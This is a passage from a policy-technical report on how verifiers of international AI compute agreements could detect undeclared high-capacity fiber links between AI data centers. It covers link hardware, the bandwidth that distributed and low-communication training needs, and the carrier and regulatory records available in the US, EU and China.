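# Verifying high-capacity fiber links between AI compute sites

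## What a fiber link between two AI sites is made of, and why an agreement might check it

An inter-site link is a fiber-optic connection between two AI sites (data centers or campuses whose chips train or run large AI models). Most of it is ordinary telecommunications equipment: strands of glass in a buried cable, lasers at each end and, on long routes, amplifiers housed in small buildings along the way. Several AI sites connected by enough of this equipment can train one model together, roughly as a single larger site would.

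Fiber links matter to AI agreements that limit the computing power allowed at each site. Per-site caps are attractive because a large data center is hard to hide and its chips can, in principle, be counted, but a training run can be split across smaller sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run that needs 100,000 H100s (the Nvidia chip that is the usual yardstick for AI computing power). The run could use 20 data centers with 5,000 each, and a monitor looking only for buildings that hold 100,000 would miss it. Two of the eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) include ceilings on processing speed, which have the same problem because someone has to decide which chips count as one computer, and that depends on the cables between them.

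So the verifier, the state or body that checks whether the parties keep the agreement, has to know which sites are linked. Owners would declare some of those links, but the verifier would have to find any that went unreported. The hard case is an unreported fiber link between two declared sites that are each under the cap.

### Training across sites today

Microsoft's Fairwater sites in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, and near Atlanta are the clearest public example of linked AI sites. GeekWire reports that they are roughly 700 miles and five states apart. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a dedicated network, the AI WAN (wide area network), that lets the two sites work on the same training job. The company gives land and electric power as its reasons for building so far apart.

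Microsoft announced the link in November 2025, a month after the Atlanta site began operating. The first Wisconsin building did not start up until April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*, and WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (2026) reported its completion that June. The announcement is good evidence that Microsoft built a connection, but weaker evidence of when the sites began training together at full scale.

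Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centers through satellite images, filings and company statements, estimates the Wisconsin site's computing power at 446,000 H100-equivalents. Its *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* gives 769,000 for the Atlanta site. If an agreement capped each site at 800,000, both would comply, but together they would have about 1.2 million, 50% more than the cap for a single site.

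Google has said it trained Gemini across multiple sites, and OpenAI has said it used several clusters for GPT-4.5 (Lockwood, *Multicluster training*). Meta's Prometheus, in Ohio, has 27 data centers on six campuses, according to *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026). Five campuses lie within 6 km of each other and the sixth is 75 to 80 km away. Kan and colleagues expect later Meta links to reach 2,000 km. Besides the shortage of power and permits, developers can have a legal reason to train across sites, because some training data is not allowed to leave the place where it is stored (*Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network*, 2026).

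Joining sites for a single training run may remain unusual. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* predicts that companies will prefer one large campus where they can get enough power, because long links add points of failure and a good deal of engineering work. But a per-site cap would rule out that large campus, and the developers who most wanted a large run would have the most reason to join sites. Cost would probably not stop them. Epoch AI estimates that a hypothetical network connecting 23 sites along 4,800 km of fiber would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

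### From one chip to another

In the simplest form of joint training, each site keeps a full copy of the model and uses its own share of a batch of data to calculate how the model should change. The sites then exchange their results and update their copies. This section follows one bit of such an update from a chip in Wisconsin to a chip in Georgia. The route is a composite, because Microsoft has described the inside of its sites and Meta has described much of what lies outside.

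Data starts in a rack of up to 72 chips and passes through two tiers of Ethernet switches, as Microsoft's *Infinite scale* explains. To leave the site, it must pass through another layer of switches, which gathers traffic from many buildings. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) calls this layer backend aggregation. Its switches need deep buffers, memory that holds data in transit, because on a long cable data keeps arriving after the receiver has signaled the sender to pause. The switches appear in purchase records, and an inspector could see them inside the building but not from outside.

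The next component is the transceiver, which turns the electrical signal into light. According to Meta's *10X Backbone* (2025), the company used to do this with standalone boxes called transponders, each drawing up to 2 kilowatts. It now uses plugs that fit into the switch or router and add 10 to 15 watts each. A rack that once served one fiber pair (two strands, one for each direction) now serves four, so an inspector has less equipment to notice. The type of plug still indicates the link's approximate length, since Meta uses one kind up to 3 km, another up to 10 km, and a third, called ZR, beyond that. Very long links may still need bulkier equipment. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) describes long-haul routes as needing a full set of telecom equipment, including transponders.

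A multiplexer then combines the light from many transceivers onto one strand, with each transceiver on its own wavelength, or channel. Meta puts 64 channels on a fiber pair, which cuts the number of strands it needs by a factor of 64. Long links tend to use multiplexing to save fiber, while a short link can use many strands and very little equipment. The multiplexer, too, is visible only to someone inside.

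The strand leaves the building in a cable, often through a meet-me room, where outside carriers' fibers connect to customers' equipment. The construction outside can be conspicuous. Meta's *Building the Backbone of AI* (2026) describes work in New Albany, Ohio, where the company pulled cables of 864 and 1,728 strands through a bank of 36 conduits, which are buried pipes for cable. The trench was 6 to 9 feet wide and 14 to 20 feet deep, and the city let Meta cut through a lane of traffic to dig it. Other physical signs of a link include cable vaults in the ground and huts where crews join the fibers. The paper records include construction permits and rights-of-way, the legal rights to lay cable along a strip of land.

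New Albany is a poor guide to a 700-mile route, though. The project joined sites a few kilometers apart with an enormous number of strands, and Meta contrasts its trench with the usual telecom build of two 1.25-inch conduits. The permits also covered all 36 conduits when only some were to receive cable at the start, so a permit of that kind shows where cable may run but gives little indication of how many strands are there.

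A long link may not need a new trench. Some of the fiber in Microsoft's AI network was new, and Microsoft had acquired the rest years earlier and repurposed it. Spare fiber is common because digging costs far more than the fiber itself. Patel and colleagues describe builders who lay hundreds or thousands of pairs at once and leave many of them unlit for future demand. A developer that takes over this unlit, or dark, fiber leaves a record in the form of a contract, either a lease or an indefeasible right of use (IRU), which gives a customer the use of particular strands for a long term. If the developer already owned the strands, the contract could predate the agreement that the verifier is trying to enforce.

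Light fades as it travels, so a long route needs amplifiers. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) simulates training over a line with an amplifier every 80 km. At that spacing, the Wisconsin–Atlanta route would have more than a dozen. They sit in small roadside huts, often in remote places. According to Meta's *ILA Evo* (2025), the failure of one takes down the whole intercity route. A hut occupies land and draws power, and a new one may need a planning permit. It is also the only equipment on a long link that stands in the open, well away from either site. A passer-by cannot tell whose light goes through it, because one hut can serve many strands and many customers.

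At the far end, the bit goes through the same sequence in reverse, from a device that separates the channels to a transceiver, switches and finally a chip. The trip takes at least 5.6 milliseconds, based on Epoch AI's figure of 5 microseconds per kilometer for light in fiber. In practice it takes somewhat longer because cables do not run straight.

A verifier can look for a link at both ends and compare what it finds, though the comparison can be complicated. In the design Meta now uses for new locations, data centers and long-haul cables both connect to rings of fiber around a metropolitan area. The strand that leaves the data center is therefore different from the one that leaves the area, and someone has to trace the joint between them.

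### Route miles and fiber miles

Companies usually report the size of a network in fiber miles, which are easy to confuse with route miles. A route mile is a mile of cable path. A fiber mile is a mile of one strand, so a cable with 864 strands has 864 fiber miles for every route mile.

Microsoft says that it delivered more than 120,000 new fiber miles across the United States in a year. That is enough for about 171 strands along a single 700-mile route, which would easily fit in one cable, or for 139 miles of an 864-strand cable. Microsoft has not said how it distributed the fiber, so the total is not enough to determine how many strands join Wisconsin to Atlanta or how much of the country the new routes cross. Even short routes can add up to a large total. Meta's Ohio cluster needed 2.1 million km of fiber within a radius of 10 km, about eleven times Microsoft's nationwide figure.

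More route miles mean more digging, permits and huts, which a verifier might notice from outside. A link's capacity grows with the number of strands, which is much harder to see. Going from 100 strands to 800 in the same trench changes very little above ground.

### A path, its capacity and its traffic

A verifier who asks whether two sites are linked may want to know whether a continuous path of fiber connects them, how much data that path can carry, or how much it actually carries.

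The verifier is looking for a high-capacity path, not just any fiber link, because practically every data center is already connected to every other through some outside fiber. An ordinary business internet line would be useless for training a large model across two sites. In one second, by Epoch AI's figures, a 10-gigabit line could transmit the updates for a model of only about 560 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

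Capacity depends on the number of strands, the number of channels on each and the data rate of each channel. The strands stay in place for decades, but an afternoon's work at the two ends can change the rest. Operators often light a few channels at first and add others as demand grows, as Patel and colleagues note. It therefore helps to distinguish what a link can carry with today's equipment from what the same strands could carry fully equipped. Public statements tend to blur this distinction. Lockwood quotes a Microsoft executive saying in 2025 that the AI WAN supports up to 400 terabits, but that figure covers the whole network and doesn't give the capacity of any one route. Eight fiber pairs would be enough to carry it at the 51.2 terabits per second that Meta gets from each pair, and they would use only 16 of the strands in one 864-strand cable.

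Traffic is the only one of the three that could show two sites training a model together, and it is by far the hardest to observe. The verifier would need continuing access to working switches, or a tap on the line. Meta secures the connections between its aggregation switches with MACsec, a standard for encrypting Ethernet links, so a tap would not reveal the contents. The volume of traffic alone would not show that the sites are training together, since the same fiber may be used to copy stored data or serve customers.

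If an agreement requires the declaration of any path between two AI sites whose capacity exceeds a stated threshold, a verifier can search for undeclared links without examining traffic. The verifier then has to establish that a path exists and roughly how much it could carry, and both leave evidence in physical objects and records. Such a rule also covers links with innocent uses, and a lower threshold covers more of them.

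## How much capacity multi-site training needs

To set a capacity threshold for declared links, a verifier has to know how much data joint training sends over them, which depends mostly on the size of the model. The sites exchange updates that contain one number for each of the model's parameters (its adjustable values), so the data sent at each step is about as large as the model itself, whatever the batch size.

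The capacity needed in each direction is:

capacity = (bits per parameter × number of parameters) ÷ (time allowed − light delay)

Most published estimates assume 16 bits per parameter. Every parameter counts, even in mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their parameters on any one word. The time available for sending the data is the time allowed minus the light delay (5 microseconds per kilometer), because nothing arrives at the far end until that delay has passed.

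Two sites can send each other their whole updates, so the formula applies to them unchanged. With more sites, the total depends on how they add the updates together. In the ring that Epoch AI describes, data travels around in both directions at once, and each link carries slightly less than one full update each way. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) assumes a ring that needs 1.75 times as much capacity for eight data centers as for two.

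Other estimates are close to the formula's. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, calculate that a model with 671 billion parameters produces an update of 1.34 terabytes. With a 10-second step, that is about 1.1 Tbps each way. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) reports simulations for a model of the same size with a 20-second step. The formula gives 537 Gbps for this case if the exchange may take as long as the calculation. In the simulations, a 324 Gbps link keeps the chips busy half the time, and a 687 Gbps link keeps them busy 95% of the time.

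### A ring of 23 sites

In October 2025, Epoch AI described a hypothetical 23-site network that is near the upper end of what anyone might build. It would support a 10-gigawatt training run powered by spare capacity at gas power plants in the eastern United States, with a data center beside each plant. The model would have 72 trillion parameters and train on 2,000 trillion tokens (pieces of text).

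The time allowed for each exchange depends on the batch size. Larger batches mean fewer exchanges, but beyond a certain size they do little to improve each update. Epoch AI extrapolates from published experiments and estimates that size at 1.1 billion tokens, which means about 1.8 million steps. For the run to finish in 100 days, each step can take just under 5 seconds. Epoch AI allows the exchange to lengthen the run by at most 5%, or 250 milliseconds per step.

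An update of 72 trillion parameters at 16 bits each comes to 1.15 petabits. Light takes 24 milliseconds to cover the network's 4,800 km, which leaves 226 milliseconds to send the data. The formula gives 5.1 Pbps, which Epoch AI rounds up to 6 Pbps, or 30 times the capacity of the MAREA cable across the Atlantic. One fiber pair carries 51.2 Tbps over 64 channels of 800 Gbps each, so each link needs about 120 pairs, or 240 strands. These fit in the standard 288-strand cable that Epoch AI assumes in its cost estimate.

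Around $290 million of the network's estimated $410 million cost is for the cable route, and the other $120 million is for switches. Burying the cable costs $53,000 per kilometer, while the fiber and its casing cost only $6,700 per kilometer, so a developer who has to dig anyway saves very little by laying fewer strands.

The estimate is probably too low because it leaves out transceivers. Each link would have 7,500 channels with a transceiver at each end, for a total of 345,000 transceivers around the ring. At an illustrative $5,000 each, they would add $1.7 billion. The network would still cost little more than 2% of the $90 billion needed to build the data centers, up from less than 1%.

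In Epoch AI's design, the links carry data for about 190 milliseconds in every 5 seconds and are otherwise idle. *GeoPipe* (2025), which describes a system for training across three data centers, calls dedicated high-bandwidth networks impractical because of their cost and poor utilization. But an idle link costs little compared with idle chips, and Microsoft's network suggests that at least one large developer has reached the same conclusion.

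### Two sites and a smaller model

An undeclared link would more likely join two sites than 23. For example, two sites 1,100 km apart, roughly the distance from Mount Pleasant to Atlanta, might train a one-trillion-parameter model, sending 16 bits per parameter and taking 5 seconds per step. This setup is plausible because, according to Epoch AI, Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart in May 2025.

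If the sites pause training to exchange the 16-terabit update and allow 250 milliseconds for it, including the 5.5-millisecond light delay, they need about 65 Tbps. That is more than one fiber pair can carry, so they need two.

A developer with something to hide might allow more than 250 milliseconds for the exchange. If it allows the full 5 seconds, 3.2 Tbps is enough, which takes four channels on a single fiber pair. The chips can either wait for the exchange to finish, which doubles the length of the run, or start the next step while the last update is still traveling. The second option adds almost no time, but each site then works with slightly outdated information.

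Finally, the sites could exchange updates only once every 100 steps. Sending 16 terabits over those 500 seconds takes about 32 Gbps, or 4% of one channel.

| Case | Capacity each way | Fiber needed per link | What a verifier could find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 sites, 72 trillion parameters, exchange in 250 ms | 6 Pbps | About 120 pairs | New trenches or very large leases; most of a 288-strand cable; thousands of transceivers at every site |
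| Two sites, one trillion parameters, exchange in 250 ms | 65 Tbps | Two pairs | A contract for four strands; amplifiers along the route; equipment for about 82 channels at each end |
| The same sites, exchange spread over the 5-second step | 3.2 Tbps | Four channels on one pair | A contract for two strands, or for four channels on somebody else's pair; a handful of transceivers |
| The same sites, one exchange per 100 steps | 32 Gbps | 4% of one channel | Nothing distinctive, because an ordinary connection is enough |

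In the first case, a verifier would easily notice the trench but could not tell from it whether it held 120 fiber pairs or 12. In the second, the developer probably would not dig if spare strands already ran along the route, so the main evidence would be the contract and the equipment at the ends. The third case may not even involve dark fiber, since the four channels could share a pair with other customers' traffic. The carrier would know about the channels, but a verifier could not detect them by looking at the route.

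These results depend much more on the model and the schedule than on distance. If the two sites were 10,000 km apart, the light delay would grow to 50 milliseconds, but the capacity needed for a 250-millisecond exchange would rise only from 65 to 80 Tbps. So a verifier can't rule out a pair of sites just because they are on different continents. The capacity needed is proportional to the number of parameters, so a model ten times as large needs ten times the capacity in every row.

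Computer Weekly reports that research and technology organizations sent more than 1.2 Tbps over 3,500 km, from Amsterdam to Kajaani in Finland, in a trial that has been described as "groundbreaking". So a 3.2 Tbps link is still unusual for a research network, even though it would use only a sixteenth of the capacity of a fully equipped fiber pair.

### Low-communication training

The last row of the table is the basis for the main objection to searching for links at all. If sites can train together over ordinary connections, a developer doesn't need the fiber that a verifier would look for.

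The best-known method is DiLoCo (distributed low-communication), introduced in 2023. Each site takes many training steps alone, on its own share of the data. It then sends the difference between its current copy of the model and the copy it started from. The sites average these differences, use the average to update the shared model, and start again. Exchanging every 100 steps instead of every step cuts total traffic by a factor of 100.

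In the original version, though, the sites stop calculating while they exchange, so the link still has to be fast to keep the chips busy. In the simulations for the 671-billion-parameter model, exchanging every 100 steps cuts the capacity needed to keep the chips busy 95% of the time from 687 Gbps to 72, a factor of about ten. The 32 Gbps in the table is for sites that keep calculating throughout the exchange. If they stopped, and the exchange could lengthen the run by only 5%, they would need about 640 Gbps, which is still less than one channel.

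Newer versions remove most of the waiting. Douillard, Rush and colleagues divide the model into 24 fragments and exchange one fragment per step while training continues. In their simulation of a five-billion-parameter model trained at two data centers, with each step taking one second, ordinary training needs 113 Gbps to keep the chips busy 95% of the time, and their method needs 1.9 Gbps. Sending 4 bits per parameter instead of 16 reduces this to about 0.5 Gbps.

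Douillard, Rush and colleagues also trained a 12-billion-parameter model on eight groups of chips in different parts of the United States. Training was about as fast as with eight groups in one data center, while ordinary training over the same long-distance connections was more than ten times slower. They call the comparison with ordinary training somewhat contrived, since nobody had reserved extra bandwidth for it. The capacity used matters more to a verifier. Douillard (2026) puts it at 2 to 5 Gbps in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the work, and says that existing connections between data centers can supply this.

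*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, the best controlled comparison of model quality, compares prediction error after ordinary training and after DiLoCo with an exchange every 30 steps. With two sites, the case that matters most here, DiLoCo slightly reduced quality in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters but not in models of 2.4 billion or more. At 10 billion parameters, the error was 0.19% lower than after ordinary training with two copies of the model and 0.29% higher with four. At 35 million parameters, it was 0.7% higher with two copies and 3.9% higher with eight. The penalty grows with the number of sites and shrinks with the size of the model, and both trends favor a developer with two large sites.

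The largest public demonstration used much slower connections. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports training a 72-billion-parameter model over the ordinary internet, with up to 20 participants contributing to each update. The participants' chips spent 94.5% of the time calculating. The model scored 67.1 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 65.6 for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which had trained on nearly twice as much text in an ordinary cluster. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6 against 84.3. The comparison is loose because the models learned from different data and LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, but the results show that a working model of that size can be trained over slow links.

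Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reviews more than 100 papers and estimates that going from one site to eight lowers model quality about as much as dividing the computing power by 1.5. A naive extrapolation to 10,000 sites implies that a developer would need six times the computing power of a centralized run. The largest runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computing power of the largest ordinary ones. Their computing power was growing about 20-fold a year, against 5-fold for frontier runs, which would close the gap in five and a half years if both rates held. Epoch AI doubts that they will, because volunteers and small companies would struggle to gather enough chips.

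That doubt does little to reassure a verifier, because the developer in the hard case already has the chips in two large declared sites, and Epoch AI is optimistic that techniques will keep up on bandwidth.

Reinforcement learning makes verification harder still, because two sites can divide the work with much less need for a fast link. In this later stage of training, a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that score well. Much of the computing goes into generating attempts, which a remote site can do with a copy of the model that is several steps out of date. In INTELLECT-2, a 2025 project by the company Prime Intellect, the machines that generated attempts used four times as much computing power as those that updated the model. Dividing the work this way also avoids DiLoCo's penalty for averaging separate copies of the model.

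Some governments may come to want distributed training for reasons they would state openly. In the RAND study *Pooling Europe's compute*, Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026) argue that distributed training has matured rapidly since 2023 and could combine European clusters that are each too small for frontier work. They recommend that the European Commission assess cross-border fiber. Such an assessment would also help a verifier, at least for the larger routes.

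Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes that bandwidth caps and traffic monitoring are weak countermeasures to low-communication training, and favors measures such as chip tracking and whistleblower programs. The conclusion comes from a simulator whose main efficiency estimates are extrapolated, as Rahman acknowledges, from experiments that used models of at most 16 billion parameters and at most 16 model copies.

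Sarbakysh and Moskvin are more hopeful, but about a different arrangement. They put monitoring software on two machines with two chips each and trained a model with DiLoCo, exchanging updates every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the exchanges still stood out as bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes per second. Answering users' questions produced around 10 kilobytes per second. A limit between those rates could distinguish training from answering questions, but only if the verifier controls the connections inside the site. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say that an operator could trivially fake the readings in their software-only version. The method doesn't help on a busy line between two data centers, because copying files can produce bursts just as large.

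### Links worth searching for

A sensible threshold is about 1 Tbps. A 1 Tbps link is enough for ordinary training of a model with about 310 billion parameters, if each step takes 5 seconds and the exchange is spread over the whole step. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest model whose training details Epoch AI knew in 2025, has 2 trillion parameters and would need 6.4 Tbps on the same schedule. A 1 Tbps threshold would therefore still catch training at that scale if the developer used a somewhat slower schedule or sent somewhat fewer bits per parameter. A much higher threshold, such as 50 Tbps, would catch only developers who exchange updates in a fraction of a second.

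The threshold should apply to what a fiber pair could carry when fully equipped, because a pair with only one lit channel would carry 800 Gbps and fall below it. In practice, any fiber pair reserved for traffic between two AI sites should count. Channels leased on shared pairs should also count if their combined capacity exceeds the threshold. Developers could declare innocent links that meet these criteria.

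Searching for physical links is of little use below the threshold, because a connection of a few tens of gigabits per second looks like any other business connection, and large data centers would have more than that anyway. Finding no undeclared fiber between two sites would make ordinary joint training of a very large model unlikely but would not rule out low-communication training.

Whether searching for fiber is worthwhile depends on how well low-communication training works for models with trillions of parameters. Nobody has published a controlled test near that size, so a developer who relied on it would risk an expensive run on an extrapolation. For now, that risk discourages developers from using the method and gives those who want to evade the cap a reason to obtain a high-capacity link. If the published trends continue, the risk will deter developers less, and a per-site cap will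 need support from limits on the total computing power a developer can use, no matter how well the verifier can find fiber.

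## Telecom carrier records and regulatory filings

When a developer rents a connection between two AI sites, the carrier (the telecommunications company that supplies the line) has to record which fiber strands and equipment serve that customer so that it can repair the line and bill for it. Regulators see very little of this information, and a developer with its own fiber may not appear in any carrier's records.

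### What a carrier writes down

Suppose a developer orders four 800 Gbps channels between two sites, enough for the 3.2 Tbps link in the previous section. The carrier enters them in its circuit inventory, a database of the connections it sells. A typical entry has a circuit number, the customer's name, the addresses of both ends, the data rate and the equipment in between. A verifier with access to the inventory could search for circuits with an AI site at each end and add up their capacity.

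If the developer instead leases a dark fiber pair and installs its own equipment, the main record is the strand assignment. It might show that strands 37 and 38 of a cable run from a panel in one building to a panel in another and are assigned to the developer. It doesn't list a data rate because the developer's equipment sets that, and the pair could be carrying one channel or dozens.

Splice diagrams cover the stretch between the panels. A long cable consists of many shorter lengths, and at each joint a crew fuses every strand to one in the next length or in a branching cable. The diagram shows which strands are joined, so tracing a pair across the country requires following it through each diagram in turn. With a joint every 6 km, a 1,100 km route has about 180. If one entry in 1,000 is wrong, there is about a one in six chance of at least one error along the route. The carrier can resolve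 doubtful cases by sending a test pulse down the strand, but a verifier should expect honest mistakes and not treat each one as a sign of cheating.

The settings on the carrier's own multiplexers and switches are the most current record of capacity. They are also fairly accurate, since a channel with the wrong settings usually doesn't work. On leased dark fiber, though, the relevant settings are on the customer's equipment.

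Trouble tickets record faults and repairs. When an excavator cuts a cable, the carrier works out which customers have lost service and notifies them, so a ticket can connect a customer to a route even if the customer leases dark fiber. Tickets are good evidence because staff write them to get the line working again, usually without an outside inspector in mind. However, a link that has never failed may not have a ticket.

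Invoices normally list the service, its two endpoints and the price. Invoices for dark fiber don't list capacity, and a customer who paid upfront for 20 years of use may later receive bills only for maintenance and for space and power in the amplifier huts.

| Record | Does it show two named sites? | Does it show capacity? | Possible match in another firm's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit inventory | Yes, for services that the carrier lights | Yes | The customer's list of circuits |
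| Strand assignments | Yes, if one carrier supplies the whole path | Only the number of strands | The customer's lease |
| Splice diagrams | Only when someone follows them from end to end | Only the number of strands | The splicing contractor's work orders |
| Equipment configuration | Yes, for services that the carrier lights | Yes, as currently set | Usually none |
| Trouble tickets | Often, but only after a fault | Sometimes | The customer's fault report; the repair contractor's bill |
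| Invoices | Usually | Only for services that the carrier lights | The customer's payments |

A long link may not appear as a single entry in any carrier's records. A link from Wisconsin to Georgia might use one company's strands as far as Chicago, another's to Nashville and a third's to Atlanta. Each company would have a record only of its own segment, which would end at a busy junction, so no single record would include both AI sites. The verifier would have to get all three sets of records and match them at the junctions. The customer named in a record also may not be the one using the link, because carriers often sell to resellers who sell on to someone else.

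### What American regulators collect

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, publishes a National Broadband Map that shows, address by address, where companies offer internet service. The map covers only "mass-market retail service", the kind that households buy, so it leaves out customized connections such as those an AI developer would order.

A second collection, Form 477, counts the connections that customers actually have and used to include customized ones. In May 2026, the FCC's *Sixth Report and Order and Fifth Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) applied the map's definition of broadband to the form, which removes customized connections from the count. The FCC had considered counting them separately, but no one filed comments in favor, and it found that doing so would burden providers without meaningful benefit.

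A verifier loses very little from the change. Even the old form covered only internet connections, so it would not have included a private line between two data centers. The form's rules mention dark fiber only to define which companies count as having their own facilities and therefore have to report their customers.

Neither collection covers the capacity of long-distance routes on land. Carriers generally don't have to apply to the FCC before building such a route, because the agency's rules give domestic carriers blanket permission, though undersea cables need individual licenses. The FCC also receives confidential reports of major outages, which may reveal that a cable was carrying a lot of traffic, but only after it has failed.

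The FCC knows which companies to ask. It reports that 4,682 wired carriers were filing its annual revenue form at the end of 2023, and that 91% of them were small firms by the government's definition. Relatively few own long-distance routes, but the last few miles to an AI site may belong to a local carrier or an electric utility. The FCC can legally demand records from the carriers it regulates. In 2015, for a one-time study of the market for business lines, it made competing providers submit maps of their fiber routes. A verifier with the government's support could probably get similar maps, though they would soon be out of date.

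### Bandwidth reports from European data centers

European telecom regulators' records have much the same gaps. Germany, for example, requires companies to register if they run public networks commercially. Its regulator also keeps an atlas of infrastructure that could be used for broadband, including conduits and fiber lines. The atlas is useful for finding possible routes, but it is meant to help companies share infrastructure and doesn't trace each customer's strands from end to end.

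The closest thing to a regulatory record of inter-site capacity is an EU energy reporting rule. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy and water use every year, along with the total bandwidth provisioned into and out of the computer room and the amount of data that passed through that year. The definition covers all of the site's connectivity and makes no exception for fiber that the operator owns, so it includes private networks that telecom filings miss.

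A new 3.2 Tbps link would add 400 gigabytes per second (the regulation's unit) to the incoming and outgoing figures at each end. If the link ran at full capacity all year, it would also add about 12.6 exabytes of traffic in each direction. Matching jumps at two sites would give the verifier a reason to ask questions, but they wouldn't prove that the sites were linked, because the regulation doesn't require reporting where a connection goes.

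The figures are also late and coarse. Operators report the average bandwidth over a calendar year, so a 400-gigabyte link that opened on October 1 would appear as 100. They have until May 15 of the following year to file, which means a link that opened in January could go unreported for 16 months, far longer than the 100-day training run in Epoch AI's example. Each data center on a campus reports separately, and if operators take the definition literally, they include connections to the building next door, which could be much larger than a link to another city.

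Access to the figures is also limited. Member states see them only for data centers in their own territory, so the Commission alone could compare a site in France with one in Germany. The Commission and member states must keep individual sites' figures confidential, and the published totals don't include bandwidth.

Some operators publish their figures anyway. Verizon's *Information on the Reporting Data Centre* (2026) covers a site in Saint-Denis, near Paris, and gives its bandwidth for 2025 as 1.82 in each direction. The form labels this number both "Gbps" (gigabits) and "GBps" (gigabytes), which differ by a factor of eight. Incoming data averaged about 43 megabits per second over the year, which is 2.4% of the smaller capacity or 0.3% of the larger. Both are plausible, so the traffic figures don't settle which unit is correct. The site is tiny by AI standards, but an eightfold error at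 a large one could lead a verifier to miss a link or infer one that doesn't exist.

Many data centers didn't report in the first round. *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability*, a technical report on the scheme, counts 770 that did, out of an estimated 2,199, or 35%. The share was 73% in Germany but only 15% in Ireland. Operators that rent space to other companies often lacked the data because it belonged to their customers. The assessment judged the data from 76.8% of the participating data centers reliable, based on measures such as energy use and power density, so this figure is weak evidence of the bandwidth data's accuracy. The assessment lists confusion over units as a possible cause of errors.

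The EU will probably drop the bandwidth requirement. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), a draft from March, deletes it. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) doesn't list restoring it among the main changes in a revised draft from July. The July draft also exempts data centers that support defense. The Commission put forward its regulation in September, and The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) reported that the European Parliament and the Council would have two months to scrutinize it. If the deletion stands, the EU will lose its only routine bandwidth figures for individual data centers, although the reports for 2023 to 2025 could still serve as a baseline.

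### State-controlled fiber in China

In China, the state has much more control over who can own long-distance fiber. The Telecommunications Regulations require a license for basic telecom services, which include leasing out fiber, and the state must hold at least 51% of any company that provides these services. China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom own most of the long-distance network. Other state bodies, including the railways and the electricity grid, also own fiber. A private technology company connecting two distant data centers would normally lease fiber strands or capacity from a state-controlled carrier.

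The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology licenses the carriers and collects statistics from them. It publishes national totals, such as the length of optical cable, which passed 70 million km in 2024, but these don't identify customers or show the capacity between particular sites. The regulations also give the ministry planning authority over private networks, and large projects need its consent, so it should know about a major new private route, at least at the planning stage.

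China has published much about its plans to link computing centers. The national program, usually called East Data, West Computing, began in 2022 with eight hubs and ten clusters of data centers, many of them in western provinces where land and power are cheaper. A 2023 government plan set a target for direct connections between the clusters, with a delay of no more than 1.5 times the theoretical minimum. For clusters 1,000 km apart, the minimum is 5 milliseconds, so the target is 7.5. A verifier can infer from the target roughly how direct the routes should be, but not how many strands they have or how much data they can carry.

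### Companies that run their own networks

Telecom reporting duties mostly apply to companies that sell a service. US law defines a telecommunications service as one offered to the public for a fee, so a developer that carries its own data between its own sites generally falls outside the definition. The developer can lease fiber from a regulated carrier without becoming a carrier itself. Because the carrier supplies only the fiber and does not measure traffic, it may not know how much data the developer sends.

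A verifier could show that a link had to be declared without this missing capacity figure. The threshold proposed in the previous section counts any fiber pair reserved for traffic between two AI sites, so the carrier's strand assignment would be enough. An agreement that counted only the channels in use would be much harder to check, because the verifier would need the customer's own equipment records.

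Developer-owned fiber is a more serious gap, since there may be no carrier involved. The largest developers, such as Meta and Microsoft, are the most likely to own fiber. But few private networks are fully self-contained. An owner may rent conduit from another company, trade spare strands with a carrier or hire a contractor for repairs, and each arrangement puts part of the route in someone else's records.

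| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may own long-distance fiber | Private companies and public bodies | Private companies and public bodies | Mostly state-controlled carriers and other state bodies |
| Regulators' data on capacity between sites | No routine collection on land | Total bandwidth at each data center, probably ending soon | Carriers' statistics, published only as broad totals |
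| Private networks | Largely outside telecom reporting | Largely outside telecom reporting, but covered by the data center rules | Under the ministry's planning authority |
| Main difficulty for a foreign verifier | Records scattered among many companies | No record of where connections go, and many missing reports | Carriers and regulator answer to the same government |

### Errors and falsification

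Carriers' records can be badly wrong even when nobody is trying to hide a link. In 1997, FCC auditors examined the equipment records of the regional Bell companies, which then ran most local telephone service in the United States. The companies could not account for an estimated $5 billion of equipment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Audits Cite Bell Overstatements* (1999). At Pacific Bell alone, the auditors could not find $499.1 million of equipment such as switches and batteries.

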